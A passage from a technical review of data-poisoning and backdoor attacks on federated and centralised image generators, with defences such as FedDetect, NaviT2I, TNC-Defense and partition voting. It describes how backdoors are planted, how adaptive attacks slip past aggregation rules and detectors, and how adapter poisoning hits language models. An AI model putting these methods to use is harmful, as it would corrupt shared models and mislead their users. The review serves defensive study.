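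A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, describes a typical backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a small pattern to some of a client's pictures, changes their labels and trains on them. Researchers can then count how often the shared model gives the wrong label.

Some image generators use no labels. Others take a label or description as input, and an attacker who swaps it changes what the model draws rather than how it classifies a picture. A generated picture also carries more meaning than a label, as *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (2023) points out, so an attacker can aim to change particular pixels or what the picture shows. Researchers therefore judge an attack by picture quality or by how closely the pictures match the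 attacker's content.

The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A program passes real and generated pictures through an image-recognition network and summarises each set by the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the network's internal values. It then computes

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

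where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. Scores depend heavily on the dataset and the number of pictures, so they are comparable only within one experiment. FID also ignores what the user asked for. A generator that drew perfect cats for "dog" and perfect dogs for "cat" would get an excellent score.

### How a generative adversarial network learns

Most of the experiments used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, an older kind of generator than diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The discriminator $D$ takes a picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the picture is real. Training adjusts the two in turn:

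$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to push its output $D$ towards 1 on real pictures and towards 0 on generated ones, and adjusts the generator to raise $D$ on generated pictures. The generator never receives a real picture and gets information about them only through the discriminator, so it learns nothing useful from a discriminator that judges by the wrong feature.

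A discriminator can also be so accurate that the generator gets only a weak correction from it. If $D = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, where $a$ is the discriminator's raw score for a generated picture, the gradient for the generator is $-D\,\nabla a$. $D$ is 0.5 when the discriminator rates the picture as equally likely to be real or fake, but might be 0.001 when it rates the picture as almost certainly fake. The generator's correction is then 500 times weaker for the same $\nabla a$.

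### One malicious client out of four

Jin and Li (2022), in *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, trained a GAN across four simulated clients, each with 1,000 photographs of skin lesions. The clients sent only their generators to the server and kept their discriminators, which handle the private photographs directly and could reveal them.

One malicious client followed the training procedure exactly, but all its photographs had the same small coloured square, covering less than 0.5% of the picture. Its discriminator could therefore tell real from generated pictures by the square alone. Its loss fell almost to zero at the beginning of training, while the honest clients' losses fluctuated as usual. The malicious client's generator got no useful feedback, and the server averaged that generator with the other three in every round.

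After 200 rounds, the shared generator's FID was 393.9 with the attack and 121.8 without it. Because FID is less dependable on small datasets, Jin and Li also reported the kernel inception distance, which rose from 70 to 455 (both multiplied by 1,000).

Weak feedback does not fully explain this damage, because a client with useless updates would only slow the others down. The generator's loss function may also contribute. Many GAN programs train the generator on $-\log D(G(z))$ instead, which keeps the gradient strong when the discriminator rejects a picture. If this system does too, the malicious client's discriminator would push its generator hard in a misleading direction, and averaging would spread the error to every client.

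Jin and Li call the attack a backdoor because they borrowed the coloured square from backdoor attacks on classifiers. But the damaged generator needs no trigger and makes bad images for everyone.

One of the defences produced a more worrying result. It replaced the standard loss with a Wasserstein loss, which gives the generator useful feedback even when the discriminator is far ahead. With the attack still running, the FID improved to 110.4, but the coloured square appeared in some of the generated pictures, so the generator was now biased rather than ruined. This could be worse for a virtual world, because its operator would reject a ruined generator but might release a biased one. Diffusion models have no discriminator that could get too far ahead, so an attack may well bias them rather than ruin them.

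In a larger study, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis*, Jin and Li (2023) used a GAN that takes a diagnosis, such as "benign" or "malignant", as input. They randomly divided 3,297 skin photographs, and separately 5,856 chest X-rays, among four clients, one of them malicious. They measured the damage with LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the internal values they produce in an image-recognition network. Higher scores mean less similar pictures. With a medium-sized square, the score rose from 0.67 to 1.04 for benign skin lesions and from 0.37 to 0.62 for healthy chests.

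Larger squares did not always do more damage. The medium square had the strongest effect on the skin photographs, while the largest had the strongest effect on the X-rays. Jin and Li explain that the square's size has a limited effect because the square affects the shared generator only indirectly, through one client's discriminator.

The poisoned generator also made poor training data for other models. A classifier trained on 500 real skin photographs per class diagnosed 73% of test cases correctly. Adding 1,000 pictures per class from a defended generator raised this to 80%. When the training set included more than 200 real photographs per class, adding pictures from the undefended generator gave the lowest accuracy of all, lower than using no generated pictures.

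### Detecting the malicious client by its loss

The defence in that test was FedDetect, which Jin and Li designed to detect a malicious client by its unusual losses. Each client sends the server its generator and the generator's training loss. After ten rounds, the server starts looking for outliers with an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the list of losses at random points. A value far from the rest tends to end up alone after only a few splits.

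When the server flags client $i$, it adds one to that client's count $c_i$ and reduces the client's weight in the average:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, d^{\,c_i}$$

The constant $d$ was 0.9 for the skin photographs and 0.8 for the X-rays. Because the penalty grows with each flag, clients that are flagged repeatedly lose influence quickly. After ten flags with $d = 0.9$, a client's weight is $0.9^{1+2+\dots+10} = 0.9^{55}$, or about 0.3% of an unflagged client's.

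The next table compares FedDetect with other defences. The scores are averages over both diagnoses and, for the defences, all three sizes of square.

| Defence | LPIPS, skin photographs | LPIPS, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| FedDetect | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Further training on 500 clean images per class | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Flipping or rotating the training images | 0.85 | 0.65 |
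| Robust aggregation based on the direction of updates | 1.00 | 0.79 |

A defence borrowed from classifiers can make an image generator's pictures worse, as the last row shows. The rule in that row reverses the server's step for any parameter on which too few clients agree about the direction of change. For healthy chests and the medium square, the score was 0.79 with the rule and 0.62 with no defence, so the pictures were worse with the rule than under the attack alone.

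FedDetect depends on every client, including the malicious one, running the prescribed training code and reporting its true loss. Jin and Li suggest enforcing this with trusted hardware, and consider this requirement reasonable for medical centres. FedDetect would suit an honest studio whose asset library someone else had poisoned, but would do little against a client who had altered the software and could report an ordinary loss.

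FedDetect's task was also easier because the images were divided randomly, which gave the honest clients similar data. A studio that makes cartoon animals and one that makes realistic cities might have very different losses from the start. FedDetect could repeatedly flag the more unusual studio and reduce its weight, and the formula has no step that restores lost weight.

FedDetect also works only if the attack disrupts training. In the 2022 experiments, detection lowered the FID to 131.7 on its own and to 102.5 when combined with the Wasserstein loss. But with that loss, the square had also appeared in some pictures without ruining the generator. A client that planted a discreet logo without destabilizing training might report an ordinary loss, and the experiments did not test that case.

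### Swapped labels that overall quality scores miss

In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) studied a less visible attack on GANs that take a label as input. The malicious clients relabelled all their pictures of one class as another, such as cats as dogs. In a stronger version, they also gave the relabelled pictures extra weight during local training. Shah and Ghosh simulated 50 clients and tested the attack on handwritten characters, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, the tiny photographs used in the earlier experiments.

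The result should be a mixture, as with planted images in centralised training. If the two classes are equally common, a share $\alpha$ of the clients is malicious, and each relabelled picture counts $r$ times, then the share of cats among the pictures for "dog" is

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha r}{1 + \alpha r}$$

With five malicious clients among 50 and $r = 5$, that is one third. Without the extra weight, it is one eleventh.

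On CIFAR-10, the stronger attack with five malicious clients raised the generator's overall FID only from 52.6 to 52.9, but it raised the FID for dogs from 58.4 to 84.1. Even with all 50 clients malicious, the overall FID reached only 56.0, while the FID for dogs reached 149.2. The overall FID ignores labels, so a realistic cat generated under the wrong label does little to worsen it. An operator who checked only the overall score would probably release this generator.

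Shah and Ghosh also argue that the attack is hard to see within the affected class. They derive an approximation for how far the poisoned mixture $\tilde P_t$ departs from the true distribution $P_t$ of the target class:

$$\text{KL}(P_t \,\|\, \tilde P_t) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2(P_s \,\|\, P_t)$$

KL and $\chi^2$ both measure how much two distributions differ, and $P_s$ is the distribution of the class the relabelled pictures came from. Because $\beta$ is squared, a weak attack should leave almost no trace.

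Their measurements do not support this very well. On handwritten characters, without extra weight, the estimated difference jumped from 0.4 to 40 with five malicious clients ($\beta = 0.09$) and reached 82 when all 50 were malicious ($\beta = 0.5$). The approximation predicts a thirtyfold increase between these two values of $\beta$, but the estimate only doubled. The estimates are noisy (the difference fell to 23 with ten malicious clients), but they suggest that checking each class separately could catch the attack early.

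A defender could check every class in CIFAR-10 with ten FID measurements, because the FID for a class does not depend on where the wrong pictures came from. Shah and Ghosh, whose study tested no defences, object that the defender does not know which classes the attacker chose and would have to monitor all 90 possible pairs, but measuring each class does not require knowing the pair. The harder problem is that a server in federated learning may have no real pictures to compare with. A text-to-image generator also has no fixed list of classes, so its operator could check "dog" and "backpack" and still miss "lantern".

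### Hiding stolen images in a diffusion model

In *DataStealing*, a paper from the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Gan, Miao and Yang attacked federated diffusion models to steal private images. In their scenario, an organisation's data controls prevent anyone from copying its images. An employee alters the local training so that the shared model memorises the images, each linked to its own trigger. After the server releases the finished model, the employee recovers the images from outside the organisation with the triggers.

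Their simulations had five clients, one of them malicious, and started from generators that had finished their normal training. The attacker tried to hide 1,000 private images in a model trained on CIFAR-10, 500 in one trained on CelebA celebrity faces, and 50 in one trained on LSUN bedrooms. The researchers measured success by the mean squared error between each private image and the copy recovered from the model.

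The simple attack was model replacement, in which the malicious client multiplied its update by five to cancel the averaging. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, this gave an error of 0.007. A client that only mixed poisoned data into its training failed, with an error of 0.123. The successful attack reduced the generator's image quality more, giving an FID of 12.9, compared with 6.9 after the failed attack.

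Gan and colleagues then tried several aggregation rules that compare clients' updates with one another, along with an adaptive version of the attack designed to get past such rules. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for clients whose data differ. A low copying error means the attacker succeeded.

| Aggregation rule | Simple attack: copying error | Simple attack: FID | Adaptive attack: copying error | Adaptive attack: FID |
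|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.007 | 12.9 | 0.012 | 12.9 |
| Krum | 0.145 | 8.3 | 0.086 | 30.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 0.143 | 6.2 | 0.127 | 8.2 |
| RFA | 0.119 | 6.1 | 0.123 | 8.2 |
| FoolsGold | 0.312 | 459.6 | 0.013 | 24.2 |
| Multi-metrics | 0.169 | 71.0 | 0.033 | 15.0 |

Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA stopped the simple attack and kept the generator usable. FoolsGold also prevented the theft, but the generator collapsed, which would still serve an attacker who wanted to sabotage it. Multi-metrics stopped the theft in this setting but greatly reduced the generator's quality. When all five clients had similar data, the simple attack succeeded against Multi-metrics with an error of 0.005.

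The adaptive attack got past FoolsGold and largely past Multi-metrics, and it partly succeeded against Krum. Multi-Krum and RFA kept its error above 0.10 on all three datasets, although Gan and colleagues present it as a way round advanced defences in general. They do report that Multi-Krum's protection weakens over longer training. The bedroom pictures were harder to steal, and the adaptive attack's error on them was 0.054 even under plain averaging with only 50 images to hide.

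An attacker who can make a model reproduce a chosen private photograph on a signal could presumably make it produce an advertisement or a forbidden picture instead. The experiment therefore shows that one client in five can plant specific content in a federated diffusion model. But the trigger was a pattern in the random noise from which the model starts, and ordinary users of a virtual world never alter that noise. Gan and colleagues point out that an operator could block the attack by releasing only the generated pictures and keeping the model private. This defence would not stop an attacker who tied the content to words that users type.

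The hidden images also faded after 100 rounds of further training on clean data, much like the backdoors in federated classifiers. The researchers left out two common defences, limiting the size of updates and adding noise to them, because both undermined the training of the diffusion models. An operator using either defence would need to check its effect on picture quality.

### Adapters, 3D scenes and the missing experiments

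Research on federated generators is moving away from GANs, the type with the most evidence about poisoning. In *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models*, Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro (2024) compared nearly 100 papers and found that newer diffusion-based systems converge better than GANs and require clients to send less data. They describe the integrity of federated models other than GANs as an unsolved problem.

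Studios that wanted to train an image generator together might prefer to train a shared adapter, because it is much smaller to send than the full model. Research on poisoning adapter training has mostly concerned text. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) attacked federated adapter training for language models including LLaMA and GPT-2. Each client sends its adapter's two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, separately. Only their product changes the model, but the server never checks it.

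A simplified case with single numbers shows the weakness. Suppose some honest clients send $A = 1$ and $B = -1$, and the others send $A = -1$ and $B = 1$, so the product is always $-1$. If another client sends $A = 1$ and $B = 1$, each value matches one that honest clients send, but the product is $+1$. Dong and colleagues tested only language models, but the weakness comes from the adapter's structure, so it could also affect adapters for image generators.

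In a test by Chen and colleagues, plain data poisoning again did badly against image adapters. It succeeded at most 2% of the time with ordinary training on 50 pictures, 10 of them poisoned. However, a federated client with altered software could train differently.

In *BadPromptFL*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the joint training of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and reported success rates above 90%. CLIP does not make pictures, so this result is more relevant to a virtual world's search or moderation tools than to its content generator.

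The most useful missing experiment would have several clients adapt a text-to-image model together while one of them plants a logo, and then count how often the logo appears in response to ordinary requests. If one of five equal clients filled its data with pictures of backpacks bearing the logo, those pictures would make up 20% of the total. In the centralised experiments by Jang and colleagues, a 10% share put the logo on most backpacks. The rate could be quite different in the federated case, because averaging five separately trained models differs from training one model on all the data.

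The existing experiments also provide little evidence about training across players' headsets. They had between four and 50 clients, and at least a tenth of the clients were malicious in every attack. These conditions are closer to those of a group of studios than to those of a large platform.

*F3DGS* (2026) presents a federated system in which several agents build a shared 3D Gaussian-splatting model without pooling their images, and describes two earlier federated 3D systems, FedNeRF and Fed3DGS. Searches of research preprints found no poisoning tests of federated 3D training, though such searches can miss work. FedNeRF averages the clients' network weights, so a scaled-up update could in principle overwrite its model, as it would other models trained by averaging weights.

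Such systems might also lack the protection that overlapping photographs give a single scene. If each client maps a different street, the attacker may supply the only pictures of one street, leaving no other pictures to contradict a fake statue in them.

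## Defences when one organisation holds the data

An organisation that holds all its training data can check the samples before training, limit their influence during it, and test the finished model. Checks on the data can stop many kinds of poisoning because most checks do not depend on the attacker's goal. Tests of finished models have the strongest published results, but those results mostly concern backdoors, and a test that looks for a trigger may miss a bias that appears without one.

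### Records and fingerprints of files

Provenance is a record of where a file came from, who handled it and how they changed it. A digital signature makes the record hard to forge. The creator's software computes the signature from the file and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file has not changed since. Signatures therefore expose files altered in transit or storage and files from unknown sources, but they do not expose an attacker who signs their own poisoned picture.

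Provenance is more useful once a developer has found some poison. If 40 planted lanterns all came from one account, the developer can use the record to find that account's other uploads and every model trained on them. In the metaverse survey, Wang and colleagues expect provenance to help operators trace user content to its source and identify who is responsible for it. They warn that the records are often kept in separate systems, such as different blockchains, which makes content hard to follow from one virtual world to another. Their examples, including ProvChain, which records the history of cloud files on a blockchain, come from other fields. They consider speed and trust unsolved problems at the scale of a large virtual world.

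A simpler check uses a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash. If a dataset's curators record the hash of every picture they review, a developer can reject any download that doesn't match. This stops the attack in which Carlini and colleagues replaced a harmless picture after the curators had indexed it. The check doesn't help if the picture was already poisoned when the curators indexed it, and it rejects harmless pictures that a website has since resized or compressed.

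### Limits on each contributor

If a developer accepts at most $c$ samples from each account, an attacker who wants $m$ samples in the training set needs at least $m/c$ accounts. The limit works best when it applies to each kind of object separately. With an overall limit of 100 assets per account, one account could supply all 50 logo-bearing lanterns in the earlier example, whereas the attacker would need 25 accounts if each could supply only two lanterns.

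This defence works equally well against backdoors and trigger-free biases, but only if accounts are hard to create in bulk. Some rare objects may also come almost entirely from one honest enthusiast, and a strict limit would discard most of the good examples of them.

### Filters for captions that do not match

An automatic filter can compare each picture with its caption. A model such as CLIP turns both into lists of numbers, $u$ for the picture and $v$ for the caption, and the filter computes their similarity:

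$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The filter then removes image-caption pairs that score below some threshold. A picture of a cat with a caption about a dog should score low, so the filter should catch the simple attack that Shan and colleagues tried first.

Correctly captioned poison is much harder to filter out. A picture of a hiker with a branded backpack still fits the caption "a hiker with a backpack", so inserting a logo as Jang and colleagues did barely changes the match. The pictures that Naseh and colleagues made to change the sex or clothing of professors also fit their captions, which leave those details out. Raising the threshold won't separate such pictures from clean ones, because the captions of clean pictures leave out details too. The filter also depends on a matching model that someone could have poisoned, as Zhang and colleagues showed with CLIP.

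A developer could instead search for a small detail that keeps recurring in pictures of one kind of object. Such a search would pick out a logo that appeared on a quarter of all lanterns, even if every caption were accurate. Some repetition is harmless, though, since many unpoisoned pictures of drinks cans show the same real brand.

Nightshade images also have correct captions, so finding them takes a different kind of filter. In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues presented LightShed, which learns the typical pixel changes from examples made with publicly available protection tools. It flags images that contain these changes and can remove the changes. They reported that it detected nearly all Nightshade images.

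These detectors learn from known tools, so they might miss a new way of altering the pixels. They also do not address inserted logos, which are visible parts of the picture. If developers detect a Nightshade image in art collected from the web, the artist probably objects to its use, and excluding the image rather than cleaning it respects that wish.

### Reducing the influence of single samples

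During training, a developer can limit how much one sample changes the model. The usual method, called clipping, shortens any gradient longer than a chosen limit $C$:

$$\tilde g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right)$$

If each sample's gradient is clipped to a norm of at most $C$, then $m$ poisoned samples in a batch of $B$ can move the average gradient by at most $mC/B$. This stops a single strange sample from dominating a training step.

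Clipping helps less if the poisoned samples are effective because their gradients point the same way, as in the earlier example of dogs and cats. None of the poisoned gradients in that example was unusually long, so clipping every gradient to the same length would leave their advantage unchanged.

Adding random noise to the clipped gradients can give a formal guarantee, called differential privacy. In its simplest form, it limits how far $m$ added samples can change the probability of any outcome of training:

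$$P(\text{outcome with poison}) \le e^{m\varepsilon}\, P(\text{outcome without poison})$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee but requires more noise. The outcome could be, for example, "the model puts this logo on at least a tenth of its backpacks", so the guarantee covers generators and biases that need no trigger.

However, the limit grows quickly with $m$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 100 poisoned samples, an outcome that had a 1% chance could have at most a 2.7% chance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, ten samples multiply the limit by about 22,000, which guarantees nothing. A very small $\varepsilon$ may not be practical either, because the noise it requires also hides what the model should learn from rare honest samples, such as those of a virtual world's few original creatures.

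### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi's *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) offers a stronger guarantee for classifiers. A developer splits the training set into $k$ separate groups, trains one classifier on each, and lets them vote on every test case. Each sample's own content determines its group, so adding a sample cannot move the others to different groups.

A poisoned sample lands in one group and can change the vote of only one classifier. If the winning label has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, each changed vote narrows the gap by at most two. So $m$ poisoned samples can't change the answer if

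$$m < \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}$$

With 50 classifiers and a vote of 34 to 16, eight poisoned samples cannot change the answer, however the attacker made them. The guarantee applies only to this answer, and a test case with a closer vote would have a weaker guarantee or none. It also covers only the effect of the poison, so all the classifiers could still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

A platform could assign whole accounts, rather than single samples, to groups. The limit of eight would then apply to malicious accounts, even if each uploaded hundreds of poisoned files. A vote like this would suit a moderation filter that labels items as allowed or forbidden.

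Voting is hard to apply to pictures. If 50 generators each draw a lantern, no two pictures will match well enough to count as votes for the same answer, and averaging the pixels would give a blur. The developer could instead choose one generator at random for each request, and eight poisoned samples could then affect at most 8/50, or 16%, of requests on average. That might still be enough for an advertiser who wanted to put a logo on the platform's lanterns.

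Generators that produce a sequence of tokens are better suited to voting. All 50 models could vote on the next token, add the winner to the sequence, and vote again. The same eight poisoned samples can affect at most eight models throughout, so the whole sequence is safe if every vote has a wide enough margin. In principle, this could protect a script generator or a shape generator like Roblox's Cube. However, one close vote among thousands of tokens would remove the guarantee for everything after it.

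Another drawback is that each model has less training data. Splitting Cube's 1.5 million assets into 50 groups would leave 30,000 for each model. Each model would receive about three of the 150 unpoisoned lanterns in the earlier example, which may be too few to learn what a lantern looks like.

### The advice to use adversarial training

Wang and colleagues recommend a different change to training in the metaverse survey. After warning that AI-generated scenes expose virtual worlds to adversarial and poisoned samples, they point to research that puts adversarial samples into the training set to make models more resistant. In its standard form, this method is

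$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \rho} \ell(\theta;\, x_i + \delta,\, y_i)$$

For each input $x_i$, a program searches for the small change $\delta$ that causes the largest error, then trains the model to give the right answer $y_i$ despite that change. This should make the model harder to fool with slightly altered inputs after release, a type of attack called evasion, which is distinct from poisoning.

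The formula assumes that $y_i$ is correct. If an attacker has labelled a cat as a dog, adversarial training teaches the model to label it a dog even when the picture changes a little, which may strengthen the poison's effect. An inserted logo also remains in the training picture, because the method does not check what the sample shows.

The advice might help with images like Nightshade's, whose effect depends on small pixel changes that a more resistant model could ignore. The idea is worth testing, but Wang and colleagues cite no experiment with poisoned content generators. Adversarial training would be useful for a virtual world's classifiers, such as a filter that users try to trick with altered uploads, but it isn't a general defence against the poisoning that the survey describes.

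### Looking for triggers in prompts

A studio that downloads a finished image generator usually can't check its training data, and some attacks don't use training data at all. EvilEdit, described below, plants a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly, which took about 17 seconds in one test. The studio therefore has to look for signs of a backdoor in how the model behaves.

One such sign is a word that affects the model's internal activity far more than its meaning should. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, use it in a detector called NaviT2I, which checks each prompt before the generator makes a picture. The detector blanks out one word or word fragment at a time, skipping very common words such as "the", and runs only the first denoising step. For the $k$th word it computes

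$$V_k = \frac{\text{change in neuron activity}}{\text{change in the prompt's meaning}}$$

where a text encoder measures the change in meaning. It then divides the largest $V_k$ in the prompt by the average of the lower values. A high result means that one word stands out from the rest, so the detector flags the prompt.

The first step is enough because the prompt has the most influence while the picture is almost pure noise. Zhai and colleagues support this with a mathematical bound and an experiment that switched prompts partway through generation. The finished picture followed the early prompt, even when the later prompt controlled more of the steps. Checking a prompt took 1.2 seconds on average, compared with 7.4 and 33 seconds for earlier detectors.

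The earlier detectors rely on the trigger taking over the whole picture, so that the other words in the prompt no longer affect it. This happens when a backdoor always produces the same fixed image, but not when it adds a small patch or replaces only one object, such as a dog in a park. Zhai and colleagues tested eight attack settings and measured how often each detector scored a prompt with a trigger higher than one without. On average, NaviT2I ranked the two correctly 96.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the best earlier detector.

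Its weakest result was against EvilEdit, whose trigger was an everyday adjective and noun. The ranking was correct 85.5% of the time, but only 71.7% of the detector's yes-or-no decisions were right, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a serious weakness for virtual worlds, because a trigger made of ordinary words is the kind that builders would type by accident.

Zhai and colleagues also tried to design attacks that would evade their detector. One used a writing style, biblical English, as the trigger so that no single word would stand out. It worked on only 28.5% of prompts containing the trigger and was also activated by 16.3% of ordinary prompts. This suggests that the attack is difficult, but it doesn't show whether the detector would catch a better version.

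False alarms could be a larger problem in daily use. The detector flags any prompt that scores more than 1.2 standard deviations above the average for clean prompts. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would flag about 11.5% of clean prompts. The rate can be lower, since in one setting the detector classified 98.9% of prompts correctly when half of them contained a trigger. But on a real platform hardly any prompts contain a trigger. If one in 1,000 did, and the detector caught 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 11.5%, fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would be real attacks.

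### Watching how the predicted noise changes

From one denoising step to the next, a diffusion model's prediction of the noise normally changes smoothly. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, found that a trigger can disrupt this pattern. Their system, TNC-Defense, measures the average squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

$$\text{TNC}_t = \text{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t, \hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

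The defence first records the normal range of values at each step from 500 clean prompts, then flags any prompt whose value at any checked step is too far above that range. The limit varies from 2.5 to 6 standard deviations because predictions fluctuate much more at some steps than at others.

The generator computes these predictions anyway, so the test adds almost no work. It also doesn't need the model's weights, so an outside auditor could use it on a commercial generator if the supplier shared the predictions, whereas NaviT2I needs access to the model's internal activity.

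The next table gives the share of correct decisions each detector makes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 when half of the prompts contain a trigger. The middle column comes from NaviT2I's designers, and the last two come from TNC-Defense's designers.

| Attack | Effect of the trigger | NaviT2I, original test | NaviT2I, retest | TNC-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single token | Adds a patch | 91.4% | 91.4% | 93.8% |
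| BadT2I, sentence | Adds a patch | 79.2% | 74.5% | 91.2% |
| VillanDiffusion | Produces a chosen image | 98.9% | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| EvilEdit | Replaces an object | 71.7% | 63.4% | 74.4% |
| Personalised backdoor | Replaces an object | 95.6% | 52.7% | 74.9% |

In the last row, NaviT2I's score went from nearly perfect to little better than guessing. Wang, Gu and colleagues explain that this backdoor mainly disturbs the middle and later steps, while NaviT2I checks only the first. The two teams may also have used different versions of the attack, so the gap does not prove that either test was wrong, but it shows that a detector's score can depend heavily on the details of the backdoor.

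Neither detector is designed to find a bias that affects every request, because both learn what is normal from the suspect model. If the model puts a logo in all kinds of pictures, the supposedly clean prompts also produce the logo, and its effect becomes part of the normal range. A logo that appears only on backpacks might disturb the predictions for the word "backpack", but neither paper tests such a bias.

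### Inspecting the model instead of its prompts

NaviT2I and TNC-Defense can only flag a trigger when somebody uses it. A test of the model's weights could find a backdoor before release. In *STEDiff*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) observed that planting a backdoor makes gradients build up abnormally in certain weights, and that only some denoising steps matter much for learning the backdoor. Their detector combines traces of both effects and reaches a detection rate of up to 99.8%.

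That figure is a best result, so it does not measure how the detector performs on a typical attack. Attackers can use the same observations. Pan and colleagues planted backdoors up to 15 times faster and with 82% less graphics memory by concentrating on the weights and steps that matter.

Pan and colleagues designed their weight-based detector for backdoors. Testing a model's weights could in principle also reveal a bias that needs no trigger, because learning to add a logo changes the weights too. But learning a legitimate art style also changes them, so a detector would have to distinguish between the two.

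Another approach is to reconstruct the trigger, which *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026) does for backdoors triggered by a pattern in the starting noise. The pattern shifts a poisoned model's predictions in a related way at every step, so a program can search for the pattern that best explains all the shifts. The program then has the model generate pictures from noise containing the recovered pattern. If the pictures all look alike, the model probably has a backdoor, since a clean model would produce varied pictures.

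The paper reports almost 100% detection across three types of diffusion model. Its method assumes that the model responds roughly linearly to the pattern, and the researchers warn that this may not hold for generators that take text. These backdoors are less of a threat in virtual worlds, whose users can't normally alter the starting noise.

### Removing a backdoor

Once TNC-Defense has flagged a prompt, it can use that prompt to repair the model without knowing which words are the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions of the prompt that keep the original wording, so each one still contains the trigger. The suspect model and a trusted clean model both generate images from these prompts. The repair then trains the suspect model on the clean images, with an added loss term that pushes apart its noise predictions for the clean and poisoned images. The repair changes the model's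 behaviour only at the denoising steps where the detector found something unusual.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the repair on four of the attack settings, leaving out VillanDiffusion. The next table gives the averages. FID here compares pictures for ordinary prompts with those from a clean model.

| Repair | Attack success | FID, ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 42.9 |
| REFACT (edits the text encoder) | 48.5% | 43.0 |
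| UCE (edits the image network) | 23.2% | 90.2 |
| TNC-Defense at all denoising steps | 29.7% | 43.5 |
| TNC-Defense at the unusual steps only | 1.5% | 42.4 |

The repair worsened FID in three of the four settings, including EvilEdit, where it rose from 36.3 to 44.4. The average FID does not show this side effect because a large improvement for the personalised backdoor, from 54.8 to 35.1, offset the losses.

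The trusted clean model is a demanding requirement. In the tests it was an unaltered copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that the attacks had poisoned. A studio with both copies could discard the poisoned one and use the clean one. Repair makes more sense when the poisoned model has something the studio wants to keep, such as a custom art style, but then the clean model cannot generate reference pictures in that style. The experiments don't show how much of a custom style would survive the repair.

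Retraining can also fail without any obvious sign, as Gao and colleagues found when they retrained a model with the GhostSplat backdoor too mildly.

### A benchmark of defences

Most of these results come from the people who designed the defences. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) offers a more independent comparison of nine attacks and four defences. It used GPT-4o, a model that can answer questions about pictures, to judge whether each picture contained what the attacker wanted and whether pictures for ordinary prompts matched the request.

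The next table covers attacks that replace a dog with a cat in Stable Diffusion 1.5. T2IShield finds the trigger and edits the model so that the trigger no longer means anything. The other defence replaces words in the prompt with synonyms to try to break the trigger. The values after each defence are the original scores plus the reported changes.

| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, T2IShield | Success, synonyms | Correct content on ordinary prompts, no defence → T2IShield |
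|---|---|---|---|---|
| RickRolling | 96.8% | 0% | 100% | 83.4% → 0% |
| BadT2I | 40.3% | 0% | 83.3% | 83.9% → 0% |
| Personalised, textual inversion | 88.7% | 0% | 40.0% | 84.3% → 0% |
| Personalised, DreamBooth | 51.3% | 0% | not reported | 70.9% → 0% |
| EvilEdit | 61.1% | 0% | 45.0% | 83.0% → 0% |

T2IShield seems to have stopped every attack, but only by leaving the model unable to draw anything correctly. Exact zeros for five different attacks are suspicious, and a fault in the test could explain them as well as a fault in the defence could. The zeros for attack success are therefore not evidence that the defence repaired the model.

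Replacing words with synonyms barely changed ordinary pictures, but its effect on the attacks was inconsistent. It cut the success of the textual-inversion attack by more than half and doubled that of BadT2I. The triggers for RickRolling and BadT2I were unusual characters rather than words, so replacing words would not reliably remove them. Rewording might also have weakened the benign part of the prompt that counteracts the trigger. A platform could first strip invisible characters and lookalike letters from prompts, which would take little effort and block triggers of this kind.

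Defences against triggers in the starting noise had mixed results. TERD separated triggered noise from clean noise perfectly for three attacks. Elijah, which tries to remove the backdoor, clearly weakened one attack but had no measurable effect on another that used an invisible trigger. Lin and colleagues conclude that the field still needs an effective defence.

The benchmark covers only image generators. Lin and colleagues plan to add speech and video, but it does not yet test the voices or moving avatars that a virtual-world developer might need. Its attacks are also backdoors, so a defence could score well and still miss a generator that puts a sponsor's logo on ordinary backpacks without a trigger.

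### Testing for a bias that needs no trigger

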